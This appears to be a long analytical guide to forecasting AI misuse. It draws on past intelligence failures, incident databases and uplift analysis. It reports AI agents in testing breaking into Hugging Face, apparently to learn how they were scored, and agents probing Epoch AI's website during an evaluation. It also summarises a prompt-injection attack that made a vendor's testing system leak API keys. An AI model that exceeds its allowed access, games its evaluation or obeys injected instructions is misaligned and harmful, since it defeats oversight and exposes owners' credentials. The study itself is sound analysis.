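Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, American agencies had repeatedly warned that al-Qaeda had the capability and the intention to attack Americans, but they thought an attack was most likely overseas. The Federal Bureau of Investigation believed that al-Qaeda could do little inside the United States and that any members there were under surveillance. Sixteen of the nineteen hijackers had no known link to the group, which seems to be why al-Qaeda chose them.

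In October 2002 the Indonesian group Jemaah Islamiyah bombed the tourist district of Bali and killed 202 people, 88 of them Australian. Australia's security service had rated the threat to Australians in Indonesia as high for a year. But a month before the bombing, Australia's defence intelligence agency pointed out that attacks had tended to be on Southeast Asian targets rather than Western ones.

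Before the 2002 Bali bombings, Britain's Security Service, MI5, rated the threat to British diplomats in Indonesia as high and the threat to other British interests there one level lower. In September 2002 it learned that terrorists were discussing attacks on tourists in nightclubs, and a grenade attack on an American diplomat's residence failed, but MI5 left the lower rating unchanged. The Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the British agencies, called this "a serious misjudgement" in its *Inquiry into Intelligence, Assessments and Advice prior to the Terrorist Bombings* (2002). It reasoned that terrorists tend to move from well-guarded targets to softer ones, and that Western tourists in Bali crowded into a few nightclubs. It still thought that nobody could have prevented the bombings with the intelligence available.

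The third case is the clearest use of the formula. On 26 May 2005 Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre wrote that no group had both the intent and the capability to attack the country, and lowered the national threat level from "severe general" to "substantial". Six weeks later four British men killed 52 people on London's transport system. A second group had also been preparing an attack, but its bombs failed to explode on 21 July.

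The Intelligence and Security Committee (2006) found that the centre made its judgement after investigators had followed up and discounted their earlier leads, and when officials wrongly believed that disrupting plots in 2004 had weakened the terrorists. The committee considered the decision reasonable. It thought the decision was unlikely to have affected the chances of preventing the attacks, because the separate rating for land transport never changed. The centre had also warned its readers that an attack "might well be mounted without warning".

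### Whether the formula suits small groups

Vandepeer uses these cases to argue that Singer's formula, which was made for states, is too simple for terrorist groups. Before analysts can judge a cell's capability and intent, they must discover that it exists and who belongs to it. Its capability may consist of ingredients anyone can buy, as it did in London. Its intent is in the minds of a few people, who may be undecided. On 21 July, for example, one of five men carrying bombs in London abandoned his in a bin.

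Past behaviour is a poor guide too. Vandepeer found that after an attack, agencies tended to write that it showed the group's continuing intent and capability. He points out that the opposite may be true, because suicide attackers are dead and the target has usually tightened its security.

This describes the difficulty persuasively, but the three cases can't show that the formula caused the failures, because Vandepeer chose attacks that had come as a surprise. Two years before the London bombings, British officials raised the threat level because of credible intelligence about a plot by another small group, al-Qaeda members in the UK, and the authorities disrupted the plot and arrested them. Finding out whether the formula works worse for small groups than for states would require counting the successes as well.

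A shortage of officers also contributed to some of the failures, and a better definition of threat would not have fixed it. Hughes reported in *MI5 'starved of funds' in run-up to July 7 attacks* (The Independent, 2009) that MI5 had been able to properly track less than 1% of its suspects, and that it had been alerted to the ringleader nine times without following up the leads.

Vandepeer suggests that analysts should also consider the target and the environment in which a group might emerge. The Bali bombing is the best evidence for this. In 2004 a majority of an Australian Senate committee concluded that the agencies should have paid more attention to Bali's vulnerability, because around 200,000 Australians visited each year and the bars had virtually no security. In a dissenting report, Senators Brown and Stott Despoja quoted an Australian intelligence report from September 2001 that described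 a tourist hotel in Bali as an important symbolic target. The heads of the agencies replied that a concentration of Australians did not by itself make Bali a more likely target than other places. This disagreement is hard to settle fairly because everybody now knows where the bomb went off. In London, transport was an obvious target, but knowing it was vulnerable did not help predict who would attack or when. Vandepeer did not test whether his broader model would have produced better forecasts.

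He is right, though, that the formula leaves out actors nobody has found. The British centre's sentence shows why this is dangerous. Its analysts knew of no group that was both capable and willing, but they wrote that none existed.

Suppose there is a plot in 20 months out of every 100, and an agency detects half of them (the figures are invented). It finds a plot in 10 months and nothing in the other 90, but in 10 of those 90 there is a plot that it missed. So when the agency finds nothing, the chance of a plot falls only from 20% to about 11% (10 in 90).

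This matters a good deal for AI misuse because a forecaster will never have heard of most of the people who might attempt it. The company worried about voice cloning needs an estimate for unknown fraudsters as well as for the gangs that police are watching.

### A false alarm

Analysts can also predict attacks that never come. In December 2008 a commission set up by the US Congress and led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent published *World at Risk*. The commissioners warned that, unless the world acted decisively and with great urgency, terrorists were more likely than not to use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. They thought a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one.

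Al-Qaeda's well-known interest in such weapons was some evidence of intent, but the evidence of capability was weaker. The commissioners accepted that terrorists lacked the skill to cause mass casualties with disease, and worried more about biologists turning to terrorism than about terrorists learning biology. Their forecast therefore depended on a terrorist group acquiring expertise it lacked and using it successfully within five years.

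No attack of the kind the forecasters feared took place. In 2013 a man in Mississippi posted letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator, but nobody died. The forecast didn't specify how much harm an attack had to do to count, which also makes it hard to choose a base rate. Before 2008, no terrorist had killed hundreds of people with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, but there had been smaller attacks, including the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

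One failed forecast does not prove that "more likely than not" was unreasonable. But the commissioners had, at least implicitly, multiplied the probabilities of several uncertain steps and got more than 50%. Each step would have to be very likely to produce that result, and they had given good reasons to doubt one of them.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A the forecast of an attack can look wrong because the warning worked: the government strengthens its defences and the attacker gives up. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) discusses this problem, which other writers call the self-negating prophecy. Riehle recounts that General Martin Herem, on taking command of Estonia's defence forces in 2018, reportedly told his intelligence chief that failure was written into the chief's job description. If the chief warned of a war and mobilisation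 deterred the enemy, people would call it a false alarm, and if he gave no warning and war came, they would blame him.

The objection that a warning may have prevented the attack is serious, but it is also a convenient excuse for any forecast that fails. A forecaster who claims to have prevented an attack should be able to say who changed what as a result. Arrests followed the British warning of 2003. The Graham-Talent commissioners have a weaker case. In January 2010 they gave the US government a failing grade for its readiness to respond rapidly to a biological attack, so they can hardly argue that it had taken their advice on that point. Some warnings also fail to prevent what they predict. Biden published intelligence about Russia's plans partly in the hope of stopping the invasion, but Russia invaded anyway.

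Forecasting attempts separately from successes helps because better defences may stop an attack but leave evidence that somebody tried. A forecaster can also give two probabilities, one assuming that defences stay the same and one allowing for expected changes. Sometimes a potential attacker will be deterred without leaving a trace, and it is more honest to leave such a forecast unscored than to count it as correct.

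Scoring forecasts can also miss failures altogether. Riehle describes a 1951 British review of 36 assessments of Communist intentions, which rated 25 as correct, three as incorrect and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". The review did not count the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 or North Korea's attack on South Korea in 1950 as errors, because the analysts had made no forecast of either.

### Whether the two factors can be judged separately

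Another objection to the formula is that capability and intent influence each other. People acquire tools because they have a use for them, and having the tools may give them ideas. Attackers who can't reach an embassy may decide to bomb a nightclub instead.

Analysts can deal with this by estimating intent only among those who have the capability, then multiplying the two figures. Suppose that 10% of fraud gangs can clone a voice convincingly and 10% want to use a cloned voice for fraud. If the two were unrelated, 1% of gangs would have both. But most gangs with the software probably bought it for that purpose. If 60% of the capable gangs also have the intent, the true figure is 10% × 60%, or 6%. Analysts must also avoid using one piece of evidence twice, for example by treating the purchase of the software as proof of both skill and determination.

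Some critics add that capability gets too much attention because it is easier to count than intent. *Terörizm Kaynaklı Tehditlerde İstihbarat Kurumlarının Tehdit Değerlendirmesi* (Övet, 2020) is a Turkish article on how intelligence agencies assess terrorism. In it, Övet repeats the argument that states usually assume their rivals have bad intentions and so judge the threat by capability alone. On this view, the United States and the Soviet Union each based their security on the other's capability during the Cold War, which made both less secure. Övet still concludes that capability and intent are the main things to assess.

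The complaint fits Ukraine, where analysts gave too much weight to the parts of capability they could count, but not Iraq, where a belief about intent outweighed weak evidence of capability. Analysts can be biased towards either factor, depending on which one they feel surer about. A reasonable precaution is to list the evidence for each factor separately and check whether either list is nearly empty.

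### Whether structured techniques improve accuracy

After the intelligence failures over Iraq and the 2001 attacks, Congress passed a law in 2004 that led to formal standards for American intelligence analysis. Analysts must now describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and consider alternatives. Reviewers grade a sample of reports against these standards, but they usually leave out the accuracy standard because accuracy is hard to judge. As Riehle points out, high grades don't show that the analysts were right. Robert Cardillo, a senior DIA official, reported in 2010 that his agency's reports had steadily improved against the standards, but this may mean only that analysts had become better at following them.

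Agencies also teach structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to counter common errors of reasoning. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, devised by Richards Heuer of the CIA. The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis, marks in a grid whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis, and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

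A grid for the Iraqi tubes would have columns for centrifuges and rockets. Evidence that the tubes could be used in centrifuges would count for little, since they could be used in rockets too. Their exact match with Iraq's existing rockets would count for more, because it would be expected if they were for rockets and an odd coincidence if they were for centrifuges. The technique has done poorly in tests, which is a little surprising because it seems like the right way to think about the problem.

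Paul Lehner and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), tested whether the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses reduced people's tendency to give more weight to evidence for the hypothesis they already favoured. It did so only among participants with no experience of intelligence analysis.

David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami then measured accuracy directly in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018). They asked 50 intelligence analysts to estimate how likely it was that a person belonged to each of four tribes, given statistics about the tribes from which the correct answer could be calculated. Half of the analysts had just learned the technique and used it. The other half worked however they liked, and were slightly more accurate. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to be consistent with one another and then averaged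 them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%.

In another paper on the same group, *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019), Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel found that the trained analysts had not followed all of the steps, so the technique might do better if analysts applied it more carefully. The task was also artificial, since an analyst facing a real threat rarely has tidy statistics. But the technique's supporters have had decades to show that it makes forecasts more accurate, and these experiments give no good reason to think it does. The grid may still be worth drawing because it lets a colleague see which evidence the analyst relied on. There is better evidence that asking several people and averaging their answers improves accuracy.

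### A checklist of errors

A forecaster can look for these signs before publishing an assessment, and a reader can look for them afterwards.

| Error | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Inferring capability from intent | There is little evidence of capability once you set aside what the actor is thought to want |
| Inferring intent from capability | The only evidence of intent is that the actor has the tools |
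| Holding a theory that nothing could disprove | Analysts explain contrary evidence as concealment, and can't name a finding that would change their minds |
| Counting one source several times | Reports that seem to agree all come from the same informant |
| Counting only what is easy to count | The assessment has figures for equipment but nothing on skill, morale or organisation |
| Treating "none found" as "none exists" | There is no estimate of how many actors the search would miss |
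| Assuming that past behaviour will continue | All the evidence comes from earlier attacks, with nothing on what has changed since |
| Ignoring the target | One rating covers a whole country or industry, although some targets are much less protected than others |
| Assuming that a missing skill will soon arrive | The forecast depends on a step, such as recruiting an expert, that has no probability of its own |
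| Excusing a false alarm as a success | Nobody can point to an arrest, a seizure or a new defence that followed the warning |

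## Writing a forecast that can be checked and recording what happens

The Graham-Talent commissioners never said how much harm an attack had to cause for their forecast to come true. Forecasts of AI misuse often have the same fault. Two people could agree about every attack that took place over two years and still disagree about whether the forecast "AI will increase cyber attacks" was right.

Resolution criteria are the conditions, fixed in advance, that determine whether a forecast came true. For AI misuse, they need to specify the actor, the act, the target, AI's role in the act, the size of the harm, the date, and the source used to judge the outcome. If the criteria are good, an optimist and a pessimist looking at the same evidence will agree on whether the forecast came true.

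### Rewriting a vague judgement

In January 2024 NCSC judged it almost certain that over the next two years AI would "increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks". This forecast has the hypothesis, verbal probability and timeframe that PHIA asks for, but it is still very hard to check. "Volume" could mean attempts or successful break-ins, and NCSC didn't name a measure of either. Attacks might increase because there are more criminals or more badly protected devices, with AI contributing little. They might also fall without proving NCSC wrong, because it expected defenders' use of AI to offset some of the effect.

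The agency did suggest a test, writing that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of cyber operations would "indicate that threat actors have been able to effectively harness AI". But this test assumes that AI caused the increases, which is the claim that most needs checking.

It helps to split the judgement in two. To find out whether attacks increased, a forecaster can choose a regular survey of British businesses and predict that the share reporting an attack will rise. AI's part needs a forecast of its own, such as this one:

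| Part | Original judgement | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Not specified | A criminal or criminal group, not a state |
| Act | "Cyber attacks" | Breaking into computers to steal data or demand a ransom |
| Target | Not specified | Companies or public bodies, at least one of them British |
| AI's part | Increases volume and impact | A generative AI model wrote the code or ran the commands for the break-ins; writing emails does not count |
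| Size of harm | "Impact" | At least ten organisations lose data in one campaign |
| Date | The next two years | Break-ins between 24 January 2024 and 23 January 2026 |
| Deciding source | Not specified | A court judgment, or a report by police or an AI developer based on their own evidence, published by 23 January 2027 |

The new version is much narrower, so the original "almost certainly" can't carry over to it. AI could help with thousands of small attacks without any one campaign reaching ten organisations. A forecaster can keep the breadth of the original by writing several narrow forecasts, each with its own probability. The new version would also be an unfair test of NCSC, because anyone choosing thresholds in December 2026 already knows a lot about what happened.

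The checkable version has separate dates for the break-ins and the evidence because people often discover misuse late. On 2 September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly used voice-cloning technology. They said more than 20,000 victims had lost NT$900 million or more (about $28 million). The gang had started work in 2022, but the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, did not list the case until November 2026. A forecaster who had predicted such a scam by the end of 2023, and checked as soon as that date passed, might have recorded a miss. The database shows the gap between each incident and the first report of it, which gives forecasters some idea of how long to wait before checking.

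The criteria should also set a standard of proof. Many titles in the database contain "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly", so a forecaster has to decide beforehand whether an allegation is enough. Forecasts about the number of entries need a fixed date for the count, because totals for past years can change, as they do in Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* when the underlying database changes.

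Some words in a forecast need a definition before anyone can score it. In May 2025, for example, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* rated the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" as unlikely by 2027. To score that judgement, someone has to know whether an attack still counts as fully automated if a person chose the target.

### Five stages of misuse

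A forecaster who writes that criminals "will use AI" for something should also say how far they have to get. There are five useful stages:

| Stage | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Attempted | Somebody tried to use AI to do harm, whether or not it worked |
| Used in an operation | AI did some of the work in an attack, fraud or campaign against a real target |
| Caused harm | Somebody lost money, data or privacy, or suffered in some other way |
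| Caused harm at scale | The harm passed a threshold that the forecaster set in advance |
| Caused harm that would not have occurred without AI | The actor would have failed, or would not have tried, with the best other tools available |

A researcher who demonstrates an attack to get the weakness fixed has not reached even the first stage, because they don't intend harm.

A case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows how much the stage matters. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigated a Russian-speaking actor it calls GTG-50020, who had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. The actor fed malicious instructions to an AI vendor's automated testing system, causing it to reveal the credentials it held. These included API keys, which let software use an AI model at the key owner's expense. The actor used the stolen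 keys to continue attacking the vendor and other targets, and later used similar techniques to attack about thirty AI companies in four days. The actor tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but all of them failed.

| Stage | Getting the unreleased model | Stealing from the AI vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | Yes | Yes |
| Used in an operation | Yes | Yes |
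| Caused harm | No | Yes, the actor took the keys and used them |
| Caused harm at scale | No | Depends on whether attacks count or only confirmed thefts |
| Caused harm that would not have occurred without AI | No | Cannot be judged |

So the forecast "criminals will use AI to try to steal an unreleased model" came true, but without the words "try to" it would not have, at least in this case. The last row is the hardest to judge because nobody can rerun the campaign without AI. GTG-50020 was already a capable thief, who had taken about 26 gigabytes of data from one earlier victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. But attacking thirty companies in four days would be a lot of work for somebody without AI agents.

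"At scale" also means little until the forecaster chooses a unit. Scammers once used a video call with AI-generated colleagues to trick a finance worker into sending them $25 million. The Taipei gang allegedly took a similar sum from more than 20,000 people. Both frauds pass a threshold of $20 million, but only the second passes a threshold of 1,000 victims.

It is better to ask about the scale of harm and AI's contribution to it separately, because the fifth stage is not simply a more serious version of the fourth. A bully who uses AI to make a convincing nude picture of a classmate, and could never have drawn one, does harm that depends on AI, though perhaps to only one person. A gang that clones a director's voice to steal £5 million might have stolen the same amount with a forged invoice.

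For most public forecasts, "used in an operation" and "caused harm" are the easiest stages to check, because they leave evidence that outsiders can see. Failed attempts are often visible only to the company whose model someone tried to misuse.

### Harm that nobody intended

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported the following month that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test scored them. Because no person intended the break-in, it was not AI misuse and doesn't fulfill a forecast of misuse. It would have been misuse if an employee had told the agents to break in.

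Incident databases cover accidents as well as misuse, so anyone counting misuse has to read the entries and remove the accidents. The AI Incident Database, for example, has an entry for agents that tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, in late October 2026 while the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs was evaluating them. It also lists a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in Japan.

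### The incident record

The incident record is the collected public evidence of AI misuse, from databases, developers' reports, police figures and the press. Nobody designed it to measure how common misuse is, and its sources work quite differently.

People submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors review them. Its incident numbers had passed 1,820 by mid-November 2026. In one of his regular roundups of new entries, *AI Incident Roundup*, Daniel Atherton (2026) sorted the 148 added between May and July 2026 by theme. The largest groups were scams and impersonation, with 27 entries, and political influence, with 25. Another 37, a quarter of the total, involved robots and other physical systems or errors in legal and other formal records, and most of these resulted from accidents or carelessness.

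The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an automatic monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups reports of the same event. In November 2026 the monitor had about 18,900 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. This total isn't a count of cases of harm, because it includes hazards, which are events that could have led to harm but did not.

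Police and fraud figures count crimes that victims, banks and companies report. They are useful for measuring total losses, but a category such as "investment fraud" doesn't show whether the fraudster used AI, and the victim may not know. Investigations can sometimes establish both the losses and the method, as prosecutors in Taipei say they have done, but usually for only one gang at a time.

AI developers have evidence that nobody else has, because they can see what people ask their models to do. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all publish reports on misuse of their own models. Anthropic covered activity it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and the covert copying of its models' abilities by other AI companies. Its investigators described selected cases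 and tried to judge AI's uplift in each by how much it had added to the operation's speed, scale and depth.

These sources overlap. Our World in Data's chart uses data from the AI Incident Database by way of another publication, the AI Index. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system in which language models sort the same database's entries into categories. A forecaster should therefore count a rise in all three as one piece of evidence.

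### Two studies of reported cases

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to find out what people were doing with generative AI tools. The researchers, all from Google or its sister organisations, collected media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. They used a tool that searches social media, blogs and news sites, and added their own keyword search. After removing duplicates and irrelevant reports, they had 191 cases. They defined misuse as deliberate, so they left out accidents. Two researchers read each report and recorded the tactics and, where they could tell, the goal.

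| Goal | Uses of a tactic | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing public opinion | 66 | 27% |
| Making money from products or services | 51 | 20% |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18% |
| Research and testing | 37 | 15% |
| Harassment | 16 | 6% |
| Terrorism and extremism | 4 | 2% |
| Cyber attacks | 3 | 1% |
| Other or unclear | 27 | 11% |

The total is 249 because one case could involve several tactics. The most common tactic was impersonating a real person. Nearly nine in ten cases used the ordinary functions of AI tools, such as making pictures or imitating voices, and few required much technical skill. Almost all attacks on the AI systems themselves were demonstrations by researchers, and only two were real-world examples.

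Marchal and colleagues defined misuse fairly broadly, including people who filled Amazon with low-quality AI-written books and politicians who used AI to make themselves look better. Such uses may be objectionable without being threats in the intelligence sense. The counts are also out of date, because they cover a period when a chatbot could help write a phishing email but could not run a long hacking operation.

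Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC. They did not use the OECD monitor, because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader. Two researchers coded each case for who was harmed, how, and the cause. Malicious use was the most common cause, with 198 cases (40%). Problems with how developers collected and used data followed with 86 cases, and undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI, such as students cheating, with 80.

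The main problem was made-up information in systems that produce text, and malicious use in systems that produce pictures, video or sound. Much of the malicious use involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of real people. Most of the people harmed had not been using the AI system themselves.

When a report didn't establish whether anyone had suffered harm, the study's researchers imagined the worst case and coded that. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded somebody to have their dog put down, and the researchers assumed the advice was wrong. This is reasonable for a study of what can go wrong, but it limits what a forecaster can do with the data, because some of the 499 incidents may not have reached the "caused harm" stage.

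### What the record leaves out

Both studies relied on what journalists and the public noticed. Li and colleagues suspect that the record contains too many deepfakes, which are sensational and easy to understand, and too few cases that people have a reason to hide. Marchal and colleagues give the example of criminals using AI to disguise malicious code, which a company might discover and never disclose. This may partly explain why they found so few cyber attacks. Anthropic's 2026 report opens with a long series of cyber operations. Someone who read only the press study would think AI-enabled hacking was very rare, while someone who read only the Anthropic report might think it was the main kind of misuse. Both AI's abilities and the kind of evidence changed between the two, the abilities a great deal.

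The number of entries also depends on how much effort editors put in. While looking into fake videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton worked backwards through the local press. As a result, Kosovo, with fewer than two million people, accounts for 14 of the 25 political entries in that roundup. An earlier *AI Incident Roundup* by Atherton (2026), for November 2025 to January 2026, had 108 new entries, compared with 148 in the later one. This 37% increase in entries does not mean harm rose by 37%, and Atherton warns against treating the clusters as a measure of frequency.

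Long-term growth is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had passed 2024's total by October. But there was also much more news about AI. The OECD finds that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, while *AI incidents analysis and trends*, a presentation of the same monitor's data, describes the share as stable. Neither finding is evidence that harm is growing faster than coverage of AI, but harm could still be growing, since the total can rise while the share stays the same. Press attention also moves between subjects. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* identifies themes whose share of coverage is increasing, declining, or coming and going.

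Developers' reports have a different problem, which is that they describe selected cases. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones it had found. They are good evidence that a kind of misuse is possible, but not of how common it is or how many people tried it and failed. One of the company's headings reads "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its cases show that some individuals managed attacks of a kind that used to need a skilled team, but a collection of successes can't show what would happen if an average novice tried. Developers also have a commercial interest in looking vigilant, and perhaps in making their models look powerful.

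Each developer sees only part of an operation. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps that used Claude for the conversations and other companies' models for other tasks. It also found a political hacker who worked for a month using only stolen API keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' real owners.

Another of its cases came to light by accident. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, was secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude. One customer, who Anthropic thinks probably had links to the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data on one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The customer believed Moonshot's own model, Kimi, was answering. If it had been, Anthropic would not have seen the request, and the public would probably never have heard about it.

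The biggest gap in the record may be misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, where the developer can't see what they do. The press sometimes discovers the results, particularly when they are pictures. In the cases where Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind fake nude images, it used an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. But someone who uses such a model to sort stolen files or plan a burglary may leave nothing for anyone to find. In 2025 the NCSC thought it almost certain that most cyber threat groups would focus on commercial and open-source models, so the amount of unrecorded misuse could be large.

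Late discovery affects trends as well as single cases. The most recent months look quieter than they were because some of their incidents are still undiscovered. A fall in the latest figures may disappear a year later.

The record of AI misuse is much better for checking whether something has happened than for measuring how often. One well-documented case settles a forecast that criminals will do something at least once. Checking a forecast that a type of misuse will double requires a source that counts cases the same way every year, and most types have no such source.

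### Four forecasts worth scoring

Several published forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened. The earliest is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), written by 26 people from universities, AI companies and research institutes. The others are British government assessments, one of generative AI in general and two of cyber threats by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

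| Forecast | Horizon | Sources | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, February 2018 | Technology that existed or was plausible within five years, so to about 2023 | An expert workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and later research | Scenarios and phrases such as "we expect", without probabilities |
| UK government, October 2023 | "To 2025" | Research, intelligence assessments, expert opinion and open sources | Yardstick terms, mixed with "can" and "could" |
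| NCSC, January 2024 | Two years, though some judgements run "to 2025" | Classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources | Yardstick terms and a table of expected uplift |
| NCSC, May 2025 | To 2027 | The same kinds of source | Yardstick terms, sometimes with conditions |

The 2018 report lists 19 short scenarios, eight in digital security, five in physical security and six in political security, ranging from automated phishing to swarms of armed drones. Brundage and colleagues said that these were not "definitive forecasts" and that some might never happen. Readers can reasonably ask which of them did, but can't score them because the scenarios have no probabilities attached. The closest figure comes from a survey quoted in the report, in which 62% of attendees at Black Hat, a security conference, expected attackers to use AI within 12 months, but that is a share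 of people rather than a probability. Brundage and colleagues also made general predictions, such as that attacks would become more finely targeted, but these assumed that nobody developed adequate defences.

The government assessments are easier to score, but their dates are ambiguous. "By 2025" could mean before the year began or before it ended. The UK government also wrote in October 2023 of "the next 18 months", which would end in April 2025. Some of its statements are too vague to be judged right or wrong. It wrote that synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content" by 2026, without giving a probability or a proportion. It also said that criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in using generative AI to create novel malware, without giving a probability.

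The two NCSC assessments open with a total of 14 key judgements, nine of which contain the phrase "almost certainly". Most of those nine are broad, such as the one that AI will make parts of cyber operations more effective, so a good Brier score on them would be little evidence of skill. The more specific judgements, such as the one on fully automated attacks, are a better test.

### Rules for scoring them

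The scorer should choose which judgements to score before looking at the outcomes. Otherwise it is too easy to pick the most striking successes or the silliest forecasts. Anyone who follows AI in December 2026 will already know some of the outcomes, so the choice should follow a mechanical rule, such as scoring every key judgement about the future in the area being checked. For the 2018 report, that would mean scoring every scenario listed for that area.

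The scorer should then decide what each judgement means from its original wording, including the stage of misuse and the final date, before searching the record. If a judgement combines two claims, each needs its own verdict. If the wording has two reasonable readings that lead to different verdicts, the scorer should report both instead of choosing the one that flatters or embarrasses the forecaster.

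Whether an event happened is a separate question from how good the forecast was. If an event judged "unlikely" happens, the verdict is that it happened, recorded next to the forecast probability of 25–35%. With so few judgements, a list of probabilities and outcomes is more informative than an average score.

A scorer needs the verdict "cannot be judged" as well as "happened" and "did not happen". It applies when the forecast's wording is too vague, when a stated condition was never met, or when there is too little evidence to decide. The scorer should give the reason, because the forecaster is responsible for vague wording but usually not for missing evidence. The published total should include these verdicts, since leaving them out would make a forecaster who was often vague look better than one who made forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong.

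Some forecasts are also still open. As of December 2026, the period covered by NCSC's second assessment has not ended, however "to 2027" is read. Its predictions that something will happen may already have come true, but it is too early to say that an event it called unlikely did not happen within that period.

A scorer should record "did not happen" only if someone would have noticed the misuse. If terrorists had used AI to build a weapon that killed thousands of people, the attack would have been impossible to miss, even if AI's part in it took years to establish. If no such attack has been reported, the scorer can reasonably conclude that it did not happen. If a burglar had used an open-weight model to choose which houses to rob, there would probably be no trace, so the scorer should record "cannot be judged".

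## Judging what AI adds to an actor's capability

Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with AI than with the best tools available without it. A chatbot that explains how to pick a lock gives a burglar no uplift if a free video explains it better. Uplift also depends on the actor, since the same explanation might help a beginner a lot but be no help to a locksmith.

Not everyone uses the word "uplift" this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects conflicting definitions. RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks at how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI has used the word for the improvement from one version of a model to the next, from which a forecaster can learn nothing about criminals.

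*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) makes a useful distinction between two ways of gaining from AI. Capability uplift lets people carry out attacks they couldn't before, while throughput uplift lets attackers do more of what they could already do, or do it faster.

### Finding the obstacle

An analyst can judge uplift in three steps:

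1. List the tasks the attack needs, from choosing a victim to getting away with the money.
2. Find the task that stops this actor now.
3. Ask whether AI removes that obstacle better than existing tools or hired help would.

Suppose the telephone fraudster has everything except a convincing imitation of the director. Cloning software could then make the fraud possible, because an accomplice who sounds like the director would be hard to find. If the fraudster also lacks a safe account to receive the money, even a perfect clone adds nothing. Removing one obstacle may reveal another, so the analyst should go back to the second step each time.

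Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for obstacles more systematically. They asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat each stage of 13 major cyber attacks, such as the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack. They converted the answers into monetary costs and defined a bottleneck as any stage that made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost. Preparing the malware and other tools was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and averaged 36% of the cost. Installing the tools on the victim's computers averaged only 3%, so an AI system that did this for free would save the attacker little.

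These figures apply to skilled attackers, because the experts imagined a typical Google security specialist doing the work without AI. A stage that takes a specialist one afternoon may be impossible for a beginner, so the analyst has to repeat the exercise for the actor in question.

### A novice and an expert team

Suppose somebody with no hacking experience wants to steal a company's customer records and demand a ransom.

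| Task | Best option without AI | What AI might add |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a company and find its staff | Search engines and social media | Saves some time |
| Get a password | Buy a stolen one or copy a known trick | A more convincing email |
| Get from the first computer to the one with the records | Hire a hacker or spend months learning | The missing skill |
| Find and copy the valuable files | Look through them by hand | Saves a lot of time |
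| Collect the ransom without being caught | Existing criminal services | Little |

The third task stops this novice. They could hire a hacker, but that costs money and means trusting a criminal. The uplift therefore depends on whether an AI system can do that task for someone who doesn't understand it. If it can't, better emails will only get the novice more passwords they can't use.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes GTG-20006, an expert group whose methods and targets are consistent with Russian state espionage. Groups like this can already write malware, but they have to rebuild it whenever security software starts detecting it. GTG-20006 had AI agents test its malware against security products and modify it until it was no longer detected. The best alternative was to employ more programmers, which a state can afford. The uplift is therefore mainly in throughput, and can be judged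 by estimating how many programmers the agents replaced.

Sometimes throughput is so high that it is hard to distinguish from a new capability. Another group in the report, GTG-10007, used AI to look for unknown flaws in network equipment, and one workflow produced more than a dozen suspected flaws in a month. Rodriguez and colleagues note that finding one unknown flaw can take months of expert research. But a suspected flaw may turn out to be useless.

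### The NCSC's table

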